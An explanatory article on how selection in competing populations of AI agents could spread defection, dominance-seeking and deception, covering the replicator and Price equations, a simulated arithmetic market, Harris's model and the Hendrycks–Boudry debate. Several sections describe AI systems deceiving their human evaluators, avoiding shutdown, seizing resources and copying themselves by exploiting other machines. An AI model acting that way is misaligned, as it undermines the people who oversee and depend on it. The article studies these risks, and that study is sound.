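# Replication, defection and dominance-seeking in competitive populations of AI agents

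## What replication, defection and dominance mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with instructions, memory and tools, that acts over many steps with little human direction. People who run agents usually make new ones by copying one that works and modifying it. If successful agents are copied more often than unsuccessful ones, the make-up of the population will change, possibly in ways that nobody chose. Some researchers fear that this process could favour agents that exploit others, seize resources or crowd out rivals, harming the whole population or the people around it.

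Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a small population of this kind. Twenty agents sold answers to arithmetic problems. All ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. When an agent went bankrupt, meaning its balance fell below zero, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was an altered copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, yet within 25 rounds the population behaved quite differently from the original one.

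Replication here means creating another active agent that inherits something from an earlier one, no matter who creates it. In this market, the experimenters copied agents according to a rule. In other settings, a customer may order ten more copies of an assistant she likes, or an agent may start a copy of itself on another machine. All the agents that descend from one founder form a lineage. An agent's fitness is the number of copies it is expected to leave, and an agent with high fitness may not do what its developer wants.

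### When copying becomes selection

The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness or, for agents, differential copying), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Other writers have worded the list differently, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, described its core as still a combination of variation, heredity and fitness differences. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI agents will meet all three conditions.

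Lewontin's version specifies no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allows for cultural inheritance. It also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection can likewise act on agents that never go bankrupt. Suppose two assistants start with ten copies each, and every month users double the number of copies of the first and triple the number of the second. After three months there are 80 copies of the first and 270 of the second. Both have grown, but the second has gone from half of the population to 77%.

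Unequal copying alone does not prove selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes variants reproducing at different rates from the variation causing that difference. Without that causal link, the change may be drift, which is due to chance. To measure the effect of chance alone, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen survivors. The largest founding lineage ended with 32% of the population on average, although each founder had begun with 5%. A successful lineage is therefore weak evidence of an advantageous trait until someone has compared it with a random baseline like this one.

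AI agents can inherit weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a trained model and trains it further, so the child starts from its parent's weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning as a tree, with a pretrained model at the root and exactly one parent for every later model. Many such families exist. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, where one IBM model had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Members of a family resembled each other more than unrelated models did, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Small random mutations would produce the opposite pattern, which suggests that developers were changing the models in a common direction.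 The study compared the models' descriptive data and documentation, so it is only indirect evidence about their behaviour. A model on Hugging Face also doesn't become an agent until somebody runs it.

System prompts are a second vehicle for inheritance. They are easy to study because anyone can read the text that a child agent inherited. Variation arises when a person or another model rewrites that text.

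Memory files can also pass from one agent to the next. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that a self-improving agent, without being explicitly told to, wrote itself a tool that stored timestamped notes and kept them available to later generations. Such handovers can lose information. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had models play games with hidden rules, either as one agent that played eight rounds and kept its full history or as a chain of eight agents that played one round each and passed on a 300-character note. Across six models, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. In the games where the loss was largest, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss when the writer could consult the full record. Games that a model could learn within two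 rounds showed no loss. A simple rule, such as always undercutting the other seller, would probably survive being passed on this way better than knowledge that takes several generations to work out.

In game theory, a strategy is a rule for choosing actions. An AI agent's strategy may be stored in its weights, a prompt, a memory file or ordinary program code, and it can move between them. For example, an agent may discover a trick and write it down, and a developer may later train a new model on the notes. Biological inheritance mostly lacks this path. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mathematically compares populations whose members keep the behaviour they were born with to populations whose members learn and pass on what they have learned. Without learning, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour starts out rare, because its few carriers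 must first multiply. This dependence on initial rarity disappears when individuals pass on what they learn. Agents with inheritable memories can do this, so a population of them may change faster than the copying rate alone would suggest.

Replication leads to selection only when the copies have inherited differences. A thousand identical copies of an agent may be a security problem, but none has an inherited advantage over the others. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who regard evolving AI as a grave threat, also distinguish replication from evolution. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, and add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

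### Defection

Selection favours behaviour that leaves more copies, and sometimes that behaviour leaves everyone worse off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two research agents, working for different firms, agree to swap findings. Each can send its real findings (cooperate) or worthless filler (defect). Real findings take effort to prepare and are valuable to receive. The table shows the points for the agent in each row.

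| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **The agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

If the other agent sends real findings, an agent gets 5 for sending filler and 3 for sending real findings. If the other sends filler, the agent gets 1 for filler and 0 for real findings. An agent therefore does better by defecting, which here means sending filler, whatever the other does. Both agents face the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Promising beforehand to send real findings does not help unless something enforces the promise, because each agent does better by breaking it.

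Game theorists call defection the "dominant strategy" here because it gives a player a higher payoff than the alternative, whatever the other player does. The term does not imply control over anyone.

If agents that score more points are copied more often, defection can spread from a single agent. In a population of 100 agents, 99 cooperate, one defects, and each agent meets every other agent once. The defector averages 5 points per meeting, while the cooperators average just under 3 because each meets the defector once. The defector leaves more copies, and so do its copies, because a defector earns more than a cooperator in every mixture of the two types. If nothing interrupts the process, the whole population ends up defecting, and the average falls from almost 3 points to 1. No agent has to understand the game for this to happen. Defection is defined by payoffs, as an action that raises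 the agent's own payoff at the expense of others who would all do better if everyone refrained.

This result assumes that agents meet at random and never respond to what a partner did before. Repeated meetings allow other strategies. Two agents could take turns exploiting each other, but they would average 2.5 points, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation, so taking turns does not solve the dilemma.

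With many players, the same conflict appears as the common-pool problem. Suppose ten agents share a server, and each can send an extra batch of requests. The batch gives its sender 3 points but slows the server, so all ten agents, including the sender, lose 1 point each. The sender gains 2 points overall, while the group as a whole loses 7. If all ten send an extra batch, each gains 3 points from its own batch and loses 10 to the combined slowdown, a net loss of 7. In general, suppose taking extra from a pool shared by *n* agents gives the taker a benefit *b* and causes a total loss *c*, spread evenly across the group. The taker gains whenever *b* exceeds *c*/*n*, and the group loses whenever *b* is smaller than *c*. A larger group widens the range of *b* in which both are true. A pool that regrows from what is left, as a fish stock does, adds a second danger, because heavy use today also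 leaves less to share tomorrow.

### Three things called dominance

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a market that charged agents for every token, or fragment of text, they produced. In this market, the leading lineage made up 93% of the final population on average, compared with 32% when agents were removed at random with almost the same rate of turnover. In eight of ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. This is numerical dominance, meaning that one lineage or strategy makes up most of a population. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and could not communicate, so none could have been trying to push the others out.

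Dominance-seeking is behaviour that aims at control over other agents or over the resources they need. Signs of it are that an agent takes more than it can use, gives up some of its own gains to shut others out, or disables rivals that pose no immediate threat. Heavy consumption alone does not establish it, because an agent with a large task also consumes a lot. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that agents of well-resourced users will monopolise appointment slots or bidding opportunities. That could become dominance-seeking if the agents hold slots to keep others from getting them. Dominance-seeking need not lead to numerical dominance, because an agent can control a resource without leaving any copies, and one that spends its budget on fights may leave fewer copies than neighbours that do not fight.

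A wish to dominate is a separate matter, because it is a state inside the agent. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's information at others' expense, with or without selfish intent. He compares it to a parasitic fluke that drives ants up blades of grass, where cattle will eat them. Researchers can use simulations to count lineages and record attacks, but simulations give much less evidence of why a language model attacked. The model may have been playing a part described in its prompt, continuing the kind of story found in its training text, or pursuing a goal that a user set. The logged action can look the same in all these cases. The model's written reasoning is also output, and its relation to the real cause is uncertain. Someone who cannot get an appointment because of an agent is just as badly off if the agent had no wish to dominate, but the motive does affect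 what we should expect the agent to do elsewhere.

### Copying agents and imitating behaviour

Suppose ten out of a hundred agents flood a shared queue with requests, and a month later sixty do. This could be differential copying, in which operators shut down fifty of the restrained agents and replaced them with copies of the flooders. It could also be imitation, in which the same fifty agents kept running but started flooding after seeing that it worked, perhaps because their users rewrote their instructions. A third possibility is that the fifty run on the same model and reacted alike to a slow queue, in which case the behavior did not spread from one agent to another.

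Hendrycks counts imitation among the ways later agents come to resemble earlier ones, which fits Lewontin's allowance for cultural inheritance. A cap on the number of new agents would block differential copying but do little against imitation. Imitation also depends on what others can see, so a tactic can spread because it looks successful even when it loses money. A bankruptcy rule, by contrast, acts on an agent's accounts whether or not anybody knows why the agent failed. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language models revise their choices to follow their peers when their own confidence is low and the others seem sure. Distinguishing copying from imitation after the event requires records of which agent descended from which. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep such records for prompts, memory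 states, tool libraries and modified models.

Either way, different groups can be harmed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents' payoffs drop, and the firms that rely on them lose too. In the market that charged for tokens, the surviving agents stayed solvent even though only 10% of their answers in the last round were correct; real customers would have borne the loss. Cooperation among agents can also hurt outsiders, as when two selling agents cooperate to keep prices high and buyers pay more. When agents and people draw on the same resources, both can suffer. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release on the work of Müller and colleagues, predicts an extreme case in which an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. That prediction is an inference from biology, and no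 experiment has tested it at anything like that scale.

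## How differential copying changes a population

### The replicator equation

When agents that earn more leave more copies, the replicator equation gives the speed at which a strategy spreads. In the form used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), it is:

new share = old share × (the strategy's payoff ÷ the population's average payoff)

A strategy that earns twice the average doubles its share, and one that earns the average keeps its share. The equation applies to a large population whose members meet at random, so an agent's chance of meeting a defector equals the defectors' share of the population.

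Take the two research agents who swap findings, with payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose that 10% of a large population defect. What follows is arithmetic, not a measurement. A defector meets a cooperator nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 points. A cooperator averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. The average over everyone is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.89. In the next generation the defectors' share is 0.1 × 4.6 ÷ 2.89, or about 16%. Repeating the calculation gives about 25%, and so on:

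| Generation | Defectors' share | A defector's payoff | A cooperator's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.60 | 2.70 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 16% | 4.36 | 2.52 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.01 | 2.26 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 52% | 2.92 | 1.44 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 84% | 1.64 | 0.48 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 99% | 1.03 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

Defectors' scores also fall. By generation 4 a defector earns 2.92 points, less than the 3 each agent would earn if all cooperated. Defection still spreads because the number of copies an agent gets depends on its score relative to its current rivals, and cooperators score even lower.

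How fast defectors take over depends on how much of each agent's score comes from the game. Suppose every agent earns another 10 points from work unrelated to swapping findings. The defectors then have 14.6 points against an average of 12.89, and their share rises from 10% to only 11.3% in the first generation. They still take over, but much more slowly.

The replicator equation tracks each strategy's share of the population, so it applies whether the population is growing or shrinking. It has no term for new strategies, so a strategy that starts at zero stays at zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deliberately uses it to model imitation as well as differential copying, so both processes can produce the same curve.

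### The Price equation

The Price equation, which the scientist George Price derived around 1970, works for any trait that someone can measure, such as the average length of an agent's answers. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an agent's trait value, and *w* is its relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. Δ*z* is the difference in trait value between the agent's copies and the agent itself. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is the average over all parents.

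Cov(*w*, *z*) is the selection term. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the transmission term. It averages the changes in the trait that happen during copying, giving more weight to parents that leave more copies. If a developer's rewriting makes every prompt a little longer, average prompt length goes up even when all agents leave the same number of copies.

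The prisoner's dilemma illustrates both terms. Let *z* be 1 for a defector and 0 for a cooperator, so that the average of *z* is the defectors' share. With exact copying, the transmission term is zero and the selection term accounts for the whole rise from 10% to 15.9%. Suppose instead that careless rewriting turns one in ten of the defectors' copies into cooperators. The selection term is still 5.9 percentage points, but the transmission term is −1.6 points, so the defectors' share rises to only 14.3%.

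We can also let *z* be the payoff, which shows how selection for high payoffs can lower the average payoff. If each strategy had kept its generation 0 payoff, the shift towards defectors would have raised the average by 0.11 points. But with more defectors in the population, both strategies earn less, which lowers the average by 0.19 points. The net result is a fall of 0.07 points (the figures are rounded). The 0.19-point loss appears in the transmission term, even though the copying was perfect, because the copies live among more defectors than their parents did.

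Gardner stresses that the Price equation is a mathematical identity. It follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for every population, so it cannot predict what a particular one will do. It is useful for separating the part of a change due to selection from the rest.

### Traits that nobody rewards

The selection term requires only that a trait correlate with fitness, not that it contribute to fitness. *The causal pie model* gives the example of mice in which the gene for small bodies also produces green eyes, while large mice have blue eyes. Predators overlook small mice, so green eyes spread even though eye colour has no effect on survival. Biologists say that there is selection *for* small bodies, because size affects survival, but selection *of* both small bodies and green eyes.

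The same can happen with agents. Suppose that half the assistants on a platform write brief answers and half write long ones, and that users prefer brevity, so they copy each brief assistant three times as often as each long-winded one. Suppose also that 80% of the brief assistants skip checking their work, compared with 20% of the others, and that users never look at whether an assistant checks. In the next generation, 75% of the assistants are brief, and the share that skip checking has risen from 50% to 65%. That share will keep rising towards 80% and then stop, because once every assistant is brief, those that skip checking are no longer copied more often than those that check.

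Training a single model can have a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat the possible answers as a population in which training makes some members more common and others rarer, and they arrive at the Price equation. They first tested this approach on an artificial case with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where they could calculate everything exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality, not on the trait they were tracking. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

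Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer. They rewarded the model only for correct answers, whether or not those matched the hint. To measure deference, they gave the model the same question with two different wrong hints and checked whether its answer changed with the hint. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Estimates from the selection term closely matched the measured change in deference.

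Unlike having green eyes, however, following hints was itself a good way to earn the reward when most hints were right, so training favoured it directly even though the reward rule did not mention hints. The harm came later, when the hints were wrong. Green eyes and hint-following both show that a developer cannot find out which traits will spread just by reading the reward rule.

### A simulated market

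Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market to test whether simple payment rules would produce such effects in a population of agents. All twenty agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong.

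In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. An agent therefore had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers at the start would bankrupt it. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token of output cost one unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. Agents in the first round averaged about 309 tokens per answer, a rate that would bankrupt an agent in its fifth round.

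Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the replacement agents' prompts. It was told to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation" and could change the structure or framing and add or remove sentences and constraints. Like the agents, it had no information about how the market paid. The experiment ran each condition ten times, including a neutral condition without payments, and produced 1,751 prompts.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
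|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The wording of the prompts had visibly changed. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

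Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although no rule penalised correct answers, because it was correlated with token use. A language model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Across all the agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition, so the market did not create it. The market removed agents that wrote a lot, so the population lost the ability to multiply accurately. In the last round, the average agent still spent 160 units on an answer that earned it 100, so agents were still under pressure to write less.

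Comparing the first and last rounds alone cannot show how much of the change selection caused, because the model that rewrote the prompts may also have pushed them in a particular direction. Nettle (2020) demonstrates the problem in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* with three simulations of 1,000 singers who learn songs from the previous generation. In all three, the songs become simpler over 20 generations, and the curves look almost identical. In one simulation, the cause is selection, because singers with simple songs attract more learners. In another, learners choose teachers at random but replace forgotten details with more predictable ones. In the third, learners prefer teachers with elaborate songs but forget so much that the songs still get simpler.

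Pilgrim and colleagues could check for such habits in the neutral condition, where removal and copying were random, so any consistent change had to come from the rewriting or from chance. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (*p* = 0.117). With only ten runs, this result is weak evidence that rewriting had no effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out that it tended to make prompts more elaborate.

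If it did, much of the improvement in the accuracy market came from the rewriting. It is safer to compare the final rounds, where accuracy was 94% in the accuracy market and 67% in the neutral condition, a difference that just reached significance (*p* = 0.041). The accuracy market used more tokens than the neutral condition, but not significantly more. The token market gives the clearest evidence of selection. Its agents ended at 10% accuracy, whereas rewriting alone had led to 67%. Selection had therefore probably worked against the tendency of the rewriting, as it did for Nettle's elaborate songs, but this time selection was stronger.

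By the final round, an average of 1.3 of the 20 founding lineages survived in the token market, 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the neutral condition. The largest lineage made up 93% of the final agents in the token market, 47% in the accuracy market and 32% in the neutral condition. The 47% may understate the strength of selection in the accuracy market, where bankruptcies were rarer and only 0.74 agents were replaced per round. The neutral condition replaced two per round, so there were many more opportunities for lineages to die out by chance.

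The experimenters used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted some settings, including the rewriting instruction, in a pilot. They also wrote the rule that copied the most profitable agents. The experiment shows that selection under such a rule can change a population of language-model agents within 25 rounds, but it does not show how often real markets copy agents this way.

It also contains no defection between agents. They could not communicate, trade, set prices or take anything from one another, and an agent's earnings in a round depended only on its own answer. Even in the token market, an agent that stopped showing its work did not lower any other agent's earnings. Testing whether exploitation spreads among language-model agents would require experiments in which one agent's actions affect what another earns.

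### When AIs design their successors

Rewriting a prompt changes a few sentences, but an advanced AI might write a successor that has little in common with itself. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) examines what selection would do in that case. Researchers disagree about whether selection will govern the development of real AI at all, but Harris shows mathematically what else would have to be true for it to produce steady improvement.

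Harris starts from a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. When the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, each type's fitness is fixed, and all copies are exact, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. Since a variance cannot be negative, average fitness never falls. The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma, because a strategy's payoff changes with the mix of strategies around it. Harris keeps each program's fitness fixed but drops the assumption that copies are exact.

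Harris represents evolution as a tree. The first AI program is the root, and branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. Since the space of possible programs is practically unlimited, he assumes that a line never returns to an earlier design. Humans control fitness, which in this model is the computing power they allocate to a program's descendants, but not which successors a program proposes.

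A program's own fitness may be a poor predictor of how much its lineage will grow if its descendants differ from it in fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If both start with one copy, A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation. After three generations, B's lineage is larger, with 4 copies to A's average of 3.63. After ten, B's has 512 copies and A's has about 7.

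Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor per generation its lineage exponent. This is the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness over all future generations, or the constant factor that would produce the same total growth. The exponent is 1.1 for A's lineage and 2 for B's. When one of two competing lineages has the higher exponent, its share approaches 100%. The exponent may not exist if growth keeps switching between fast and slow over longer and longer periods, so Harris uses upper and lower bounds for such cases.

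A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's reflects the best that any of its branches will achieve. Harris describes the result as winnowing. In one example, a root program has a fitness of 1, and every program designs a slightly better successor and a slightly worse one with equal probability. The steps shrink by half each time, so fitness can approach 2 but never reach it. A lineage that steps up to 1.5 and then down to 1.25 is still fitter than the root, but none of its later programs can get past 1.5. It eventually dwindles to a negligible share of the population, as does every lineage that takes even one step down.

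Fitness need not rise in the tree, however. In the simplest counterexample, every program designs one successor, and each successor is less fit than the one before. Selection cannot act because there is only one line, so fitness can fall to zero. An AI might design a worse successor because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards a much better design.

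To rule out decline, Harris adds a condition he calls η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η, say 5%, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only copies like itself. The population then keeps a growing number of copies of the best design found so far, however badly the other successors turn out. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit and almost the whole population ends up close to it.

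A weaker condition, under which a program has a 5% chance of producing *some* successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees a minimum rate of long-run growth but lets average fitness keep fluctuating. Without the upper limit on fitness, a new program can be so much fitter than all its predecessors that its offspring far outnumber the locked copies of older designs. If most of those offspring are failures, most of the population may consist of failures, and this can happen repeatedly.

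A developer who kept old versions in service would come close to locking only if those versions continued to perform as well as before. A trading agent that was excellent last year may earn much less once its rivals have learned to anticipate it. Harris's model leaves this out because a program's fitness does not depend on the other programs. He also omits communication between AIs, strategic interaction between lineages and the formation of coalitions. In the model, AIs and humans do not respond to each other's behaviour, programs do not adjust their designs to the current population, and separate lines of code never merge. The model therefore cannot be used to predict whether AIs would cooperate with or exploit one another, but Harris can use it to study AIs that exploit their human evaluators.

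For this he assumes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from a program's real capability and one from deceiving the people who allocate computing power. He also assumes that the two are independent, so that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and being deceptive does not affect how well a program designs capable successors. Under locking and limited fitness, both parts then converge to their maximum, because selection pushes the total to its highest possible value and the total can reach that value only if both parts are at their maximum.

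Suppose capability can add up to 8 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. A fully capable and honest program has a fitness of 8, and a fully capable and deceptive one has 10. The deceptive lineage grows 1.25 times as fast each generation, so if the two start in equal numbers, it outnumbers the honest lineage by about nine to one after ten generations. The honest program's capability does not prevent this, because the deceptive program is equally capable.

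The result depends on deception adding to fitness. If evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing power, deception would reduce fitness and, under the same mathematics, selection would favour honest programs. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling people but not for gaming the tests.

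## Whether selection favours selfish and power-seeking AI

Three years before Harris, Hendrycks argued that competition would reward AIs for deceiving people, even if nobody intended it to. He claimed that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

### Hendrycks's argument

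Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story he labels speculative. Companies start by letting agents write emails and advertisements under close supervision. After months without an error, they drop the checks to save money. Later they give the agents open-ended goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because firms that hold back lose to their competitors. Rivalry between countries pushes governments in the same direction. Users also set up their agents differently. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better, and he expects agents that manipulate people, gather power or avoid being switched off to do better still. Companies copy whatever works. Eventually AIs develop new AIs, and people have little say in what the new ones are like.

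He also describes a better case, in which one trustworthy laboratory dominates the market and its researchers' intentions shape most AIs, but he thinks this is highly improbable. When many developers compete, those who build altruistic agents can lose to those who build less scrupulous ones.

Most steps of the argument are empirical claims:

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Competition makes firms and armed forces hand decisions to AI agents and check them less | Empirical, about how organisations behave |
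| Agents differ in goals, constraints and abilities, and later agents inherit some of the differences | Empirical, and already true of prompts and fine-tuned models |
| Agents that automate more work, deceive people and gain power leave more copies | Empirical, and the least tested step |
| The population becomes more selfish | Follows from the steps above, unless something else opposes the trend |
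| People lose control over which agents come next | A forecast |

Hendrycks argues that competition erodes safety, and cites as evidence the move from symbolic programs, which people can follow fairly easily, to deep learning systems, whose abilities are hard to predict. This suggests that developers will accept opaque systems in return for performance, but it does not show that they will accept selfish ones.

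Which agents leave more copies depends on what happens after an agent misbehaves. Suppose two agents each do ten jobs worth 100, and one earns an extra 50 by breaking the law. The law-abiding agent earns 1,000 and the lawbreaker earns 1,050. If customers never find out, the lawbreaker has a 5% advantage. If they do find out and a tenth of them leave, its earnings drop to 945. An agent that breaks the law only when this raises its earnings can avoid the loss if it predicts the reaction correctly, but then stricter detection also makes it more law-abiding. Selection for such agents would not produce the AIs Hendrycks predicts in his conclusion, which have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

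In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues more generally that self-preservation, deception and power-seeking all help information to propagate, so some misalignment is inevitable under natural selection. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants. Animals can benefit from helping relatives, who share their genes, or partners who will return the favour. But he doubts that these mechanisms would lead AIs to treat people well if the AIs were far more capable than people.

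The economist Tyler Cowen objected in the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had offered verbal arguments instead of a formal model, though evolutionary biology and economics have many suitable models. Cowen wanted the model to include two assumptions. The first was that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people do not try to hire ruthless employees, though some users may want a ruthless agent. The second was that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's reward to results when the employer cannot watch the work. An AI that shirked altogether would lose its funding and therefore its chance of being copied.

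Cowen's objection shows that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on how strongly people's choices favour the behaviour they want, which Hendrycks never estimated. The objection does not refute him, since modelling might have confirmed his fears.

### Dogs, airliners and reactors

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions without necessarily producing selfish AI. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, but many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders often killed dogs that attacked people or stopped breeding from them.

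Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Animals that escape this control and choose their own mates have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. For example, GPT-5 did not arise because GPT-4 made slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

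Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". His argument that AIs will evolve uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes breeding, but his argument that evolution produces selfishness relies on organisms in the wild, where nobody picks the parents. Staying alive and gathering resources almost always help a wild animal have more offspring, but the same drives can get an animal killed by its breeder. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between natural selection and breeding in an appendix, saying that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but they think the distinction determines which traits it favours.

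Boudry and Friederich support this with Godfrey-Smith's (2009) idea of Darwinian spaces. He places populations along several dimensions instead of asking whether they evolve by natural selection. Typical cases have reliable but imperfect copying, success that depends on an individual's own features, and a smooth fitness landscape, where similar designs do about equally well and a lineage can improve by small steps. Boudry and Friederich add that typical cases pass traits from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers borrow from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Above all, developers have some foresight, both when they create variants and when they choose among them.

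Not all of these differences make selfishness less likely. Borrowing makes descent harder to trace, but it could also spread exploitation faster by carrying profitable tactics to unrelated lineages. A redesign can introduce a harmful trait as well as remove one. Boudry and Friederich consider the choice among variants the most consequential dimension, and their case depends mainly on it.

An agent might evade selective breeding by behaving well until people had selected it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would need selfish aims before it had a reason to hide them, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. A Darwinian account would need agents to become slightly more deceptive over many generations without developers ever reacting effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect this. Their reply counters the claim that agents would scheme, but selection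 could favour deceptive behaviour without scheming. If evaluators give higher marks to confident wrong answers than to honest admissions of doubt, agents that produce such answers will be copied more often. Harris's model describes this kind of process and requires no selfish aim at the start.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition between companies could make AI systems selfish even if no company wants that. Aviation grew safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, engineers understood flight better, and governments regulated it. The security failures exposed by the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to expensive legal settlements for the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power also predicted that competition would erode safety, but its deaths per unit of energy are now among the lowest of any source.

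Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from nuclear reactors and aircraft. A reactor can fail in a limited number of known ways, such as losing coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI can cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand aircraft much better than they understand deep learning systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use exposes AI to many human demands at once, and that breeders worked for millennia without knowing about DNA. But they also mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene, so breeders can get unwanted traits even when they control every mating.

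Their conclusion still allows for dangerous AIs. An army could breed lethal AIs, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs, and these AIs would count as domesticated because people controlled their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs reproducing without supervision and competing for computing time and money could evolve drives for dominance and self-preservation, which would gravely endanger human societies. This could happen through human error or deliberate release. Even then, they think selection might not be blind, because sufficiently intelligent AIs could plan their own evolution. Such planning would not make the AIs benign, and Boudry and Friederich say only that natural selection would then not be the cause of the danger.

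### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS in April 2026. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

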